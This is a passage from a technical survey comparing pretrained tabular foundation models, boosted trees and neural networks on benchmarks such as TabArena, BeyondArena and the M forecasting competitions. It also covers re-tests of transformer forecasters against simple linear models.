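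In some models the final step resembles a weighted vote among similar rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), from the company that develops TabPFN, describes a classifier that computes

*p* = Σ *a*(*n*) · *y*(*n*)

where *y*(*n*) marks the class of labelled row *n* and the attention weights *a*(*n*) add up to 1. If three labelled customers get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two defaulted, the predicted probability of default is 0.8. The earlier layers determine which rows count as similar, and pretraining has shaped those layers.

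This design lets column order affect predictions, which it should not. Kumo Tabular combines each cell with the cells one and three columns further along, and its row attention uses position codes. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that combining cells this way helps the model tell apart columns with similar distributions. Kumo Tabular's largest model averages 16 predictions made with different column orders and scalings to reduce the effect of any one order.

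### From a thousand rows to a million

The first TabPFN could handle only small, clean tables. The limits have grown quickly since then:

| Version | Year | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

TabPFN-3 can also take 2,000 columns if the table has no more than 100,000 rows. Row compression made the larger tables practical, and two other changes let them fit in the memory of one graphics processor. The model computes its column summaries once and then passes the rows through the early layers in small batches, which cuts peak memory about fivefold on the largest tables. It also stores a compact record of the labelled rows, about 7 gigabytes for a million rows, so it doesn't reprocess them for each new prediction.

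A model that can process a million rows may still predict poorly from them. Qu and colleagues pretrained Kumo Tabular in three stages, on tables of 1,024 rows, then up to 10,240, then up to 60,000. After the first stage, the largest model matched its final version on real tables with up to about 1,000 training rows, and after the second, it did so on tables with up to about 10,000. Each later stage therefore helped mainly on tables larger than those the model had already trained on. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for TabDPT, a model pretrained on real tables. Among six variants, those trained on longer inputs did better on the TabArena benchmark.

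The largest Kumo Tabular model also uses at most 200,000 training rows for each of its 16 predictions and subsamples bigger tables. Boosted trees can use every row, so a pretrained model loses part of its advantage when a table is very large.

### TabArena standings in 2026

Kong and colleagues compared TabFM with 66 other configurations on TabArena's 51 datasets. The pretrained models in the table use their default settings, while RealMLP is tuned and ensembled. AutoGluon, which automatically combines many kinds of model, had four hours per task.

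| Model | Type | Classification Elo | Regression Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | Pretrained | 1769 | 2055 |
| EXAONE-Tabular | Pretrained | 1768 | 1973 |
| AutoGluon 1.5 | Automated ensemble | 1670 | 1851 |
| TabPFN-3 | Pretrained | 1642 | 1867 |
| TabICLv2 | Pretrained | 1586 | 1724 |
| RealMLP | Trained from scratch | 1437 | 1623 |

TabFM had an Elo rating of 1,785 across all 51 datasets. *TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) rates tuned and ensembled LightGBM at 1,420 against almost the same competitors. A 365-point difference means TabFM should win about 89% of comparisons with LightGBM. LightGBM had a rating of 1,532 in the 2025 TabArena results, but Elo ratings depend on the opponents, so ratings from different dates aren't directly comparable.

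TabFM's larger Elo lead over RealMLP came with the smaller reduction in error. On regression, TabFM led by 432 points, but its typical error, averaged geometrically across datasets, was only about 4% lower. On classification, it led by 332 points, and its error was about 18% lower. Elo doesn't account for the size of each win, so the regression lead may matter less to a business than it appears.

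The lead has changed hands often. In September 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that its model scored 84 points above TabFM in a tenth of the time. In the official standings of 19 October, Kumo Tabular had 1,962 points and LimiX-2, another pretrained model, had 1,952. On 10 November, Kong (2026) announced in *Mitra-v2* that Amazon's model of the same name led the single models. But Neuralk-AI reports that a newer version of LimiX-2 was first in the official standings of 16 November, 27 points ahead of Kumo Tabular. A 27-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 54%, so the order at the top means little.

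Size alone doesn't determine these rankings. In an October table published by Cheng and colleagues, Nums AI's Causilo scored 1,780 points and TabFM scored 1,781. They report that Causilo has fewer parameters than TabFM and about as many as TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2. Like TabFM, Causilo alternates twice between columns and rows before compressing each row. The smallest Kumo Tabular model, with 27 million parameters, scored more than 300 points above the best tuned networks and trees.

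Developers run many of these evaluations themselves, as the designers of TabNet and NODE did years earlier. Neuralk-AI's Seldon ranked fourth on TabArena, but Neuralk-AI's models took the top two places on its own collection of 124 datasets. A model trained only on synthetic tables can't have memorised test data, but its developers can still choose a generator or design that happens to suit a familiar benchmark. Larger collections reduce this risk somewhat. On 261 datasets from TALENT, the two larger Kumo Tabular models ranked first and second among 41 entries, ahead of 25 models tuned separately on each dataset.

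### TabFM-Auto: a language model writes the features

A model pretrained on nameless synthetic columns can't use a heading such as "systolic blood pressure". Fu and colleagues address this with TabFM-Auto, in which a language model reads the column names and a description of the task, then writes a program that prepares the table for TabFM. The program can clean the data, create new columns, choose which labelled rows to give TabFM, and adjust the predictions afterwards, all without changing TabFM's weights.

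The search starts with a program that passes the table on unchanged. Each new version gets a score from three-fold cross-validation within the training data, and the language model uses the results to write the next one. The search stops after 96 versions or six hours.

On a dataset about noise from aircraft wings, the program added the Strouhal number, a standard quantity in fluid dynamics that equals frequency times thickness divided by air speed. With this and a few similar columns, TabFM's error fell from 1.073 to 0.888. On a dataset about employees' access to company resources, where the columns are mostly identity codes, the program added 53 columns of counts, such as how many resources each manager's staff had used. This lowered the ranking error (1 minus AUROC) from 0.142 to 0.106.

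The best version of TabFM-Auto raised TabFM's overall rating from 1,785 to 2,013. To find out how much of the result came from the language model alone, Fu and colleagues gave the same agent the same six hours and let it train and combine any models except TabFM. The table shows the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model.

| Method | Overall Elo |
|---|---|
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1420 |
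| Language-model agent without TabFM | 1469 |
| TabFM alone | 1785 |
| Language-model agent with TabFM | 1980 |

Much of the benefit came from knowing what the columns mean. Errors fell by 7% to 8% on 17 datasets whose names or descriptions identified real quantities, but by 2% to 3% on datasets with anonymous or generic columns. The programs also improved other pretrained models without any further search, adding up to 143 points to TabICLv2 and 131 to TabPFN-3. They therefore captured useful features of the tables, not just quirks of TabFM.

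The comparison has some weaknesses. Fu and colleagues ran the search only on the training part of each dataset's first split, then tested the resulting program on every split, so some rows used in the search became test rows in later splits. TabFM-Auto still ranked first when they counted only the first split, so this overlap doesn't explain its lead. Some programs also computed counts from the training and test inputs together, which a bank scoring one applicant at a time could not do. Because the datasets are public, the language model may also have learned useful features from solutions published online.

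### BeyondArena: large tables and unseen groups

TabArena includes only tables suited to random splits, and most of them are fairly small. *Beyond IID* tests pretrained models under more varied conditions. Its benchmark, BeyondArena, keeps 142 of 1,128 candidate datasets. Most of the rest were duplicates, did not represent a real application, or did not come from a prediction task. Of the 142 datasets, 103 have random splits, 21 have temporal splits and 18 have grouped splits. The largest training sets have a million rows.

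The June 2026 study compared 11 models: three pretrained models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT), three boosted-tree programs, RealMLP, TabM and three simpler methods. The researchers tried 25 random settings for each conventional model and ensembled the results. The pretrained models used their default settings.

On 50% of the datasets, the pretrained models did significantly better than all the others. On another 20%, at least one of them matched the best conventional model. Conventional models were clearly better on the remaining 30% (42 datasets). These figures use the best model of each kind on each dataset, picked after the test, so an analyst who had to choose one pretrained model in advance would win less often. TabICLv2, the most successful single model, came first on 19% of the datasets.

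Pretrained models did worse on several kinds of table, including those with temporal splits, many columns, or categories with many values. But these properties often occur together. Of the datasets with temporal splits, 57% had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest. The researchers therefore added TabPFN-3 to the comparison and fitted a linear model that predicted the rank of the best pretrained model from all the properties together. Only having more than 100,000 training rows and having a grouped split were significant.

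The result suggests that dataset size accounts for much of the apparent weakness on temporal data. Changes over time may still hurt performance, though. Only about nine temporal datasets had 100,000 rows or fewer, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Grouped splits require a network to predict for new groups, such as a hospital or customer that is absent from the training rows. Pretraining doesn't prepare the network for this if the generator draws all of a table's rows from one process, without groups. Prior Labs adjusted its generator towards grouped data for TabPFN-3.5, which improved on TabPFN-3 on grouped splits, but other changes to the model could also explain the improvement.

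#### How the splits affected the result

The researchers also tested how much their choice of test split mattered. For two grouped datasets, they replaced the grouped split with a random one and compared the two model rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The values were 0.49 and 0.60, so about a quarter of model pairs switched order in one dataset and a fifth in the other. A benchmark that ignored groups could therefore lead someone to choose the wrong model for a new hospital.

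Choosing settings on randomly split validation data had much less effect. The models' ranking stayed the same, although validation splits that matched the task gave better results on average.

How the benchmark handles the group identifier, such as a hospital's code, mattered more. In datasets where each row has its own label, BeyondArena removes this column so that models cannot rely on it. Leaving it in changed the ranking considerably (tau of 0.43), and TabPFN-2.6 improved a lot, so the benchmark may understate that model's ability on grouped data.

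#### Later models and declared interests

Newer models have narrowed the gap. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena in September, but tuned and ensembled networks trained from scratch still did best on grouped, temporal and large datasets. TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these networks on grouped and temporal datasets with up to 100,000 rows. But Prior Labs let its models use the group identifier on some of the grouped datasets, so the comparison was not quite equal. Kumo Tabular took first place in October, and its lowest ranks were again on grouped splits and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows.

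The lead over boosted trees was also smaller on BeyondArena than on TabArena. In the October results that Cheng and colleagues collected, TabFM led tuned and ensembled LightGBM by 371 Elo points on TabArena (an expected win rate of 89%) but by only 124 on BeyondArena (67%). Part of this difference may come from failed runs, because BeyondArena replaces a model's missing results with those of a random forest.

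Several of BeyondArena's creators declare an interest in the outcome. Two helped create TabPFN-2.6 and TabPFN-3, two helped create TabICLv2, and one of these also worked on RealMLP. Four are affiliated with Prior Labs. The finding that pretrained models lose on large and grouped data runs against those interests. The tuning budget is a more practical concern. TabArena tried 200 random settings for most conventional models, while BeyondArena tried only 25. More tuning of the conventional models might have turned some of the pretrained models' wins into losses.

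### Biomedical tables and spectra

Biomedical tables often have few patients and thousands of measurements for each. Ng's theorem predicts that networks that cannot ignore irrelevant columns will perform poorly on such data. TabBench-Bio, a benchmark from an independent group, contains 43 such datasets with a median of 546 rows and 12,968 columns. Its standard test gives each model 100 training rows and up to 10,000 columns.

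Qu and colleagues found that the largest Kumo Tabular model ranked first in this test, although its pretraining tables had at most 100 columns. It scored 1,265 points, compared with 1,000 for a default random forest. That gives it an expected win rate of 82% against the forest, compared with over 99% on TabArena. Pretraining therefore still helps with very wide tables, but much less reliably. The top six entries were also close, with overlapping intervals in the published standings of 13 November.

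RamanBench covers Raman spectra, which record how strongly a sample scatters light at each of many wavelengths. Neighbouring columns are related, so a network designed to use their order should have an advantage. Yet Kumo Tabular took the first two places, and all three of its sizes beat RamanPFN, a pretrained model designed for such spectra. A built-in assumption about neighbouring wavelengths cannot explain this lead, because Kumo Tabular reorders the columns for each of the predictions it averages.

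### Testing the generator's role

Convolution builds useful assumptions about images into a network before training. Pretraining on synthetic tables may do something similar for tabular networks, except that an engineer writes the assumptions into the data generator and training transfers them to the weights. The generators reproduce many of the data features that researchers had found boosted trees handle well. Kumo Tabular's generator, for example, includes tree ensembles among its random functions to produce sudden jumps. It also makes some targets depend on only a few columns and includes skewed values and missing entries.

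Tests with artificial data show that some pretrained models have overcome the weaknesses of earlier networks. Neuralk-AI built tables of 2,000 rows for which it knew the best achievable accuracy. Adding 500 columns of noise reduced the ten pretrained models' accuracy, relative to that optimum, by between 0.3% and 4.3%. In another test, the label depended on whether sin(50*x*) was positive, so it switched rapidly as *x* increased. Seldon reached 91.7% accuracy, close to the optimum of 94.5%, while TabICLv2 got 50%, the same as guessing. Seldon passes each number through waves of learned frequencies, whereas TabICLv2 uses a plain linear layer. This suggests that pretraining alone does not remove spectral bias and that network design still matters, although the two models also differ in other ways.

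Cheng and colleagues ran a more direct test with TabICLv2, changing the generator but keeping the network the same. They drew functions from a wider range, made class sizes more uneven, corrected mismatches in how the generator represented categories, and stopped it from distorting numerical targets after computing them. They trained the unchanged network on the new tables, and separately trained their full model, TabAbax, which also has a revised network.

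| Version | Classification Elo | Regression Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Original TabICLv2 | 1571 | 1688 |
| New generator, same network | 1583 | 1916 |
| New generator and revised network | 1647 | 2024 |

The new generator added 228 points on regression, enough for an expected win rate of 79% over the original model. On classification it added only 12, less than the revised network added. The regression result is strong evidence that the generator can greatly affect predictions, though it comes from just 13 datasets. Cheng and colleagues made all the generator changes together, so the results don't show which one mattered most. They suspect it was the change to the numerical targets, which became smoother once the generator no longer distorted them. If they are right, a smoother prior improved predictions on real tables, which fits poorly with the idea that networks do poorly on tables mainly because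 real targets are irregular.

Qu and colleagues also used classification datasets to test changes to the generator separately from changes to the network. Like Cheng and colleagues, they saw only a small gain at first. Larger gains came in the second stage of pretraining, which introduced longer tables and more realistic imperfections at the same time. Alternating between columns and rows was the most helpful change to the network's design, and a larger network helped further, winning on 34 of 36 datasets. A better prior is therefore one of several reasons for the progress since TabICLv2.

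The mix of synthetic tables also matters. *Mitra* (Zhang, Maddix Robinson and colleagues, 2025) shifted the focus from designing networks to designing synthetic priors. Neuralk-AI summarises its main finding as a need for diversity and distinctiveness, meaning the generators in a mixture should cover many patterns without duplicating one another.

Pretraining on real tables can also work. TabDPT, which learned from real tables, scored 1,517 on TabArena in October, about 100 points above tuned and ensembled LightGBM. *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models* (Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier finding that even a single real table can provide useful pretraining, if each training task uses a different column as the target and a different selection of inputs. The main obstacles were therefore the lack of a way to turn tables, real or synthetic, into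 a large variety of prediction tasks and the lack of a network that could learn from all of them, not a shortage of real tables.

This also helps explain why the gap closed first on small tables. Many patterns fit a few hundred rows equally well, and a good prior helps choose among them. Boosted trees and networks trained from scratch need a prior less when they have a million rows, which rule out most wrong patterns. Vision transformers similarly caught up with convolutional networks once they had enough photographs. For tables, though, this explanation is hard to separate from the simpler one that the largest real tables are much longer than any used in pretraining.

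Kumo Tabular's and TabAbax's generators also discard tables whose targets are too hard to predict, to avoid wasting computation on pure noise. Cheng and colleagues warn that many real datasets have similarly weak signals, so a model trained this way may do worse on them.

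## Forecasting competitions

Most comparisons on tables come from researchers who chose the datasets and could see the test results while they worked. Forecasters have long had evidence from open contests as well. The organisers withhold the latest part of each series, collect forecasts for it, and rank them by a measure announced in advance. Each method is tuned by an entrant who wants it to win, rather than by a rival, and entrants can't see the final scores before choosing which forecast to enter.

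In M5, the 2020 contest on Walmart sales, each team could submit many forecasts but had to pick one for the final ranking. According to Makridakis and colleagues, who organised the contest, 415 of the 5,507 teams picked a forecast that beat the best simple benchmark, while 672 had submitted at least one that did. The difference gives an idea of how much it matters that teams have to choose without hindsight. Researchers who test a method on published data can choose with hindsight, even unintentionally.

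Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, complain that many papers on machine learning forecasting tested methods on only a few series, often forecast only one step ahead, and left standard methods out of the comparison. They began their study after they could not get the details they needed to check a 2017 paper on stock prices.

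### Exponential smoothing, ARIMA and MASE

Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of a series' level and moves it part of the way towards each new value:

new level = old level + α · (new value − old level)

Suppose a shop expected to sell 20 tubs of ice cream and sold 30, and α is 0.3. The new level is 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 23, which is also the forecast for the next day. The forecast is a weighted average of all past sales, with weights of 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and so on, from the most recent day back. Other versions update a trend and a seasonal pattern in the same way.

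ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and forecast errors. If the series has a trend, the method first replaces the values with the changes between them. For example, if the last change has a weight of 0.5 and sales have just risen from 100 to 110, the model forecasts a further rise of 5, to 115. Both methods estimate only a few numbers for each series, so they can work with a few dozen observations.

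To compare forecasts across series, researchers often use the mean absolute scaled error:

MASE = average error of the forecasts / average error of a naive forecast on the past data

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a model's average error by the average error of a naive forecast on past data, ignoring the sign of the errors in both. The naive forecast repeats the last value or, for seasonal data, the value from the same season a year earlier. Suppose sales in the past four months were 10, 12, 11 and 14. Repeating the last value would have been wrong by 2, 1 and 3, or 2 on average. If a model then forecasts 13 and 15 for the next two months and actual sales are 14 and 13, its average error is 1.5 and its MASE is 1.5/2, or 0.75. Because MASE is a ratio, it can be averaged over series measured in different units, such as tubs and dollars.

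Several contests have also used sMAPE, a percentage error that divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the true value.

### The 2018 re-run of M3

The M3 contest of 2000 used 3,003 time series. Its most accurate method overall was Theta, which is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with a steady drift. In 2018, Makridakis and colleagues took 1,045 of the monthly series and compared eight statistical methods with ten machine learning methods, including several neural networks. They held out the last 18 months of each series.

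For forecasts one month ahead, seven of the eight statistical methods had a lower sMAPE than every machine-learning method. The eighth, a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, still beat eight of the ten machine-learning methods. The researchers then used the two best networks to forecast all 18 months. For each network, the table shows the results from the best approach they tried.

| Method | Type | sMAPE | MASE |
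|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | Statistical | 10.89% | 0.90 |
| ARIMA | Statistical | 11.28% | 0.89 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | Statistical | 11.26% | 0.97 |
| Bayesian neural network | Machine learning | 12.09% | 0.93 |
| Plain fully connected network | Machine learning | 12.29% | 0.96 |
| Seasonally adjusted naive forecast | Statistical | 12.77% | 1.05 |

The abstract describes the machine-learning methods as outperformed on both measures and at every horizon, but the MASE results are closer than this suggests. Both networks beat simple exponential smoothing on average, and the better one's error was only about 4% higher than ARIMA's.

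Makridakis and colleagues suspected overfitting. The plain network fitted the past data more closely than ARIMA, but its forecasts one month ahead had a higher sMAPE (8.39% against 7.19%). Three of the methods with the closest fit to the past data produced some of the least accurate forecasts.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, objected that the series, which averaged only 118 observations, were too short for flexible methods. They took 90 series from other sources, cut each to 1,000 observations, and trained the methods on increasingly large samples, starting at 18 observations. Statistical methods ranked better on small samples, but machine-learning methods overtook them as the samples grew. The five machine-learning methods did not include neural networks or boosted trees, so the experiment supports the general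 point about sample size but does not show when a network would have caught up.

The re-run also restricted its two recurrent networks, which read a series step by step and carry a summary forward, to three inputs and six units for every series. The M3 test values had been public for 18 years, so the re-run was a comparison by researchers, not a contest. Theta was an obvious candidate partly because it had already won on M3.

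### M4: a hybrid wins

The M4 competition, held in 2018, used 100,000 time series recorded at intervals from yearly to hourly. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports 248 participants, 50 of whom submitted forecasts for every series. The main benchmark, Comb, averaged the forecasts from three kinds of exponential smoothing.

Slawek Smyl of Uber won the M4 competition with a hybrid method. Exponential smoothing estimated the level and seasonal pattern of each series, and a recurrent network trained across many series supplied the rest of the forecast. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that the hybrid's sMAPE was close to 10% lower than that of the Comb benchmark. The runner-up combined several standard forecasts, using boosted trees to choose the weights. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries combined mostly statistical methods. None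 of the six pure machine-learning entries beat Comb, and only one beat the seasonally adjusted naive forecast.

The contest ranked entries by the average of two error measures, sMAPE and MASE, each divided by the naive forecast's error on the same measure, so a score of 1 means an entry did no better than the naive forecast overall. *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) lists these scores alongside the score of its own network, which was built after the contest.

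| Forecast | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Best pure machine-learning entry | 0.915 |
| Best statistical entry | 0.861 |
| Runner-up, statistical methods weighted by boosted trees | 0.838 |
| Winner, exponential smoothing with a recurrent network | 0.821 |
| N-BEATS, after the contest | 0.795 |

N-BEATS consists of blocks of fully connected layers. Each block forecasts the future and also reconstructs the recent past. Much as in boosting, the next block receives only the part of the past that remains unexplained, and the final forecast is the sum of all the blocks' forecasts. The version with no components specific to time series scored 0.797, so a network could beat the winner without having exponential smoothing built in. But Oreshkin and colleagues already had access to the test values, and their best result averaged many trained models. The result is therefore good evidence that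 the six pure entries fell short of what networks could do, but weaker evidence that N-BEATS would have won the competition.

The teams' ranking also differed notably between series of different frequencies, as Hong (2020) points out in *Forecasting with high frequency data*. Yearly series could have as few as 13 observations, while every hourly series had at least 700. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) found that simple, pure machine-learning methods beat the statistical ones on the hourly data and came close to the M4 winner. This fits the objection about short series, although hourly data also differ in other ways, such as their strong daily rhythms.

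### Business forecasting on Kaggle

While the M contests still favoured statistical methods, companies were posting their own forecasting problems on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests with cash prizes. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) reviewed six of these contests. The table shows the percentage by which each winner's error was lower than that of the better of two naive forecasts. The contests used different error measures, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

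| Contest | Series | Error reduction | Winner's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales, 2014 | 3,331 | 27% | Statistical |
| Walmart sales in stormy weather, 2015 | 255 | 30% | Statistical |
| Rossmann drugstore sales, 2015 | 1,115 | 74% | Boosted trees |
| Wikipedia page views, 2017 | about 145,000 | 27% | Neural networks |
| Corporación Favorita groceries, 2018 | about 210,000 | 60% | Boosted trees and networks |
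| Restaurant visits, 2018 | 821 | 27% | Boosted trees and networks |

The Rossmann contest fits the expectation that boosted trees do best when a series comes with useful extra columns. Its winner gave XGBoost columns for promotions, holidays and recent average sales, and used a linear model for the trend, which trees cannot extrapolate. In the Wikipedia contest, which had a very large number of series and no useful outside information, neural networks took six of the top eight places.

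Networks did worse on the restaurant data, which had less than a hundredth as many series as the Wikipedia or Favorita contests. Recurrent and convolutional networks finished about 2% behind the winner, and the top teams used networks mainly to add variety to their ensembles. A Kalman filter, a statistical method that updates its estimate with each new observation, came 33rd but was only 2.4% behind the winner, so the choice of method mattered less than the ranking suggests.

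It is hard to tell how much of the shift after 2015 came from the data and how much from better software. XGBoost did not exist at the time of the first Walmart contest and was new during the second. Bojer and Meldgaard think the later datasets suited machine learning better, but note that nobody can know whether statistical methods would still win the earlier contests.

### M5: boosted trees on Walmart sales

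M5 was the first competition in the M series to be held on Kaggle. Teams forecast daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores, which gave 30,490 series. Totals by product, department, store and state brought the number of series to 42,840. Unlike M4, M5 provided prices, holidays and other events, and the days on which stores accepted food-assistance benefits.

Makridakis and colleagues compared the entries with 24 benchmarks. The best benchmark applied exponential smoothing separately to each product in each store, then added up those forecasts to get forecasts for larger groups. Only 7.5% of teams beat it, and fewer than half beat a plain naive forecast. However, the top 50 teams all had errors more than 14% lower than the best benchmark's, and the winner's error was 22.4% lower.

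Four of the top five teams used LightGBM. The winner, an undergraduate with little forecasting experience, trained 220 LightGBM models on different stores, categories and departments, and averaged the forecasts of six of them for each series. The runner-up used LightGBM for individual products and N-BEATS to correct the trend in the totals. The third-place team averaged 43 recurrent networks and beat the benchmark by 20.2%.

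M5 is not strong evidence that trees forecast better than networks. The organisers regard all 50 leading entries as machine learning, but they obtained descriptions of only 17, and they know even less about the thousands of lower-ranked teams. LightGBM was already the usual choice for forecasting on Kaggle, and participants shared scripts and advice based on it. If most teams used it, it would probably fill most of the top places even if it were no better than a network. The third-place networks also had the lowest error of any top-50 team on product sales across all stores and within states.

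The gains were largest for totals. On average, the top 50 teams beat the benchmark by 40% for Walmart's overall sales but by only about 3% for individual products. A company deciding how many units of one product to send to one store would therefore gain much less than the headline figure.

### One model across many series

Forecasters traditionally fitted a separate model to each series. The leading M5 teams instead trained each model on many series at once, an approach called global forecasting or cross-learning. In a table with one row per product, store and day, a single series has 1,913 training rows, and all the product-store series together have up to 58 million. What the model learns about holidays and price cuts from other products can then improve its forecasts for a product with a short history.

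It may seem that this should work only for similar series, but Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, showed that a global method is no more restrictive than separate ones. For example, the rule

next value = 2 × last value − value before that

forecasts 9 after 3, 5, 7 and forecasts 10 after 40, 30, 20. One rule covers every straight line, while separate models would have to estimate each slope. Montero-Manso and Hyndman also found that global linear models could compete with standard methods while using far fewer parameters. Part of the improvement that contests credit to machine learning may therefore come from training across series, which a linear model can do too.

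M5's extra inputs also helped. Adding promotions and events to one form of exponential smoothing reduced its error by about 6%, and a similar change reduced ARIMA's error by 13%. For exponential smoothing, the gain was about 25% on total sales but disappeared for individual products. Makridakis and colleagues attribute the rest of the winner's advantage to cross-learning and to its model's ability to represent nonlinear relations, but no experiment measured the two effects separately.

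M5 also differed from M4 in the number and makeup of its participants, so the two contests alone can't show why pure machine learning went from poor results to the top places. They are evidence against the idea that networks needed pretraining on outside data to forecast well, because the third-place entry's 43 networks learned from Walmart's own records. A business with only one short series doesn't have enough data of its own to do the same.

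### M6: financial assets

*The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) describes a contest on 100 publicly traded assets, such as shares. Entrants forecast how the assets would perform relative to one another and made investment decisions. They struggled to forecast accurately and had great trouble beating the market consistently. There was only a limited connection between their forecasts and their investments.

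One likely reason is that prices already reflect much of what traders know, which leaves little for any model to predict. A failure to beat the market is therefore weak evidence about whether networks or trees are better at learning patterns. It does show that machine learning's success on Walmart's sales does not extend to every kind of series.

### Domains, scoring rules and effort

M5 and four of the six Kaggle contests concerned retail sales, so most of the evidence for boosted trees comes from one industry. M4 was broader, but Brundage (2019), in *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, saw differences between its task and the problems forecasters face in practice. Other critics pointed to its small share of weekly, daily and hourly series and its lack of outside information such as prices. *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting* adds that contests have rarely tested forecasts of extreme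 outcomes or joint forecasts of interacting series.

The scoring rule can also decide the winner. M5 used a variant of MASE based on squared errors, gave more weight to series with higher revenue, and weighted each level of aggregation equally. When Makridakis and colleagues instead ranked the top 50 on every series and averaged the ranks, the winner fell to 13th and the runner-up to 47th, behind the exponential-smoothing benchmark it had beaten by 21%. Entrants had built their models for the announced measure, however, and would probably have built different ones for another. The final ranking was also based on a single four-week period.

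Contests show what skilled people can achieve with a method after a lot of work, not what a typical analyst would get from it. M5 teams made 88,136 submissions, and the organisers had no data on Walmart's stock costs, so they couldn't judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the effort. Sometimes much less work would have been enough. Bojer and Meldgaard report that one model from the winning ensemble in the 2014 Walmart contest would have won by itself, and that a weighted average of sales from the closest weeks of the previous year, with a few adjustments, came within 4% of the winner.

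## Re-tests of published neural forecasting and anomaly-detection methods

Between 2019 and 2022, several papers adapted the transformer to long-range forecasting and reported steadily lower errors on public datasets. Unlike contest entrants, the models' designers ran the comparisons themselves. Other researchers then re-tested the claims by adding simpler methods to the comparisons, changing the settings or examining the data.

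### A one-layer linear model against transformers

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) suspected in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* that much of the transformers' reported gain had little to do with attention. The transformers predicted all future steps at once (direct forecasting). The older methods in the published comparisons predicted one step at a time, using each prediction as input for the next, so their errors built up.

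To test this, Zeng and colleagues built the simplest direct forecaster they could:

forecast(*h*) = Σ *w*(*h*, *i*) · *x*(*i*)

Here *x*(*i*) are the past values, and each future step *h* has its own set of weights, which all series in a dataset share. With 336 hourly readings as input and 96 hours to forecast, the model has 336 × 96 = 32,256 weights. It can learn that traffic at 8 a.m. tomorrow will resemble traffic at 8 a.m. yesterday and a week ago, but it can't relate one series to another.

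"Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?" also tested two variants of its linear model. DLinear splits the input into a moving average and a remainder, and gives each its own weights. NLinear subtracts the latest value from all the inputs and adds it back to the forecast, which helps when the level of a series drifts.

Four of the nine datasets, known as ETT, contain sensor readings from power-grid equipment. The others cover electricity use, road traffic, weather, exchange rates and flu-like illness. The models forecast 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead, or 24 to 60 weeks for the illness data. Zeng and colleagues reported that the best linear variant had a lower mean squared error than the best of five transformers in all 36 comparisons. The reduction ranged from 0.8% to 48%, and was at least 20% in 21 comparisons. Even repeating the last value beat every transformer on exchange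 rates.

The linear models received 336 past steps and the transformers only 96. Zeng and colleagues chose these lengths to suit each kind of model, since the transformers' errors stayed flat or rose with longer inputs. But 96 steps of hourly data cover only four days, so the input left out the same weekday a week earlier. When a plain linear model also received 96 steps in another experiment, its errors on ETTh1, one of the power-equipment datasets, were 2% to 6% higher than those of FEDformer, usually the strongest of the transformers. It still won easily on exchange rates. Some of the linear models' lead therefore depended on their ability to use a longer history.

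Zeng and colleagues also shuffled the order of the input values. The table shows how much each model's error changed on average.

| Model | Exchange rates | Power equipment (ETTh1) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | +27.3% | +81.1% |
| FEDformer | −0.1% | +73.3% |
| Autoformer | +0.1% | +56.9% |
| Informer | −0.1% | +2.0% |

An exchange rate tends to stay near its latest value, so a forecast should depend on which input is the latest. The three transformers evidently did not use this information. On the power-equipment data, which have clearer cycles, FEDformer and Autoformer did rely on the order of the inputs. Both have components designed for trends or cycles, which Informer lacks. The test therefore suggests that attention with position codes did not learn to use the order by itself, but that some added assumptions about time helped. It does not show that transformers in general ignore time.

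Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the transformers lacked training data. When they trained FEDformer on one year of traffic readings instead of about 17 months, its error fell slightly at every horizon, so a modest shortage of data was not the problem. But the one-year set was less than a third smaller, so the result is weak evidence of what thousands of times more data would do.

### How far PatchTST restored the case for transformers

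Zeng and colleagues' linear model matched or beat the published results using direct forecasting without attention. They had tested only five transformer designs, so their results did not establish that transformers are unsuitable for forecasting. Later in 2022, *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues) introduced a better transformer design, PatchTST.

PatchTST cuts each series into overlapping patches of 16 steps and applies attention to the patches instead of to single readings. An input of 336 steps becomes 42 patches. It also processes each series separately with the same weights, as the linear models do, while most earlier transformers mixed all the series together at each time step. It rescales each input window to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and reverses the rescaling in the forecast.

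The table gives the mean squared error for forecasts 720 steps ahead. For FEDformer, Nie and colleagues tried six input lengths and kept the best result. The other models all used an input length of 336 steps.

| Dataset | FEDformer | DLinear | NLinear | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.233 | 0.203 | 0.210 | 0.202 |
| Road traffic | 0.621 | 0.466 | 0.464 | 0.434 |
| Weather | 0.389 | 0.323 | 0.338 | 0.320 |
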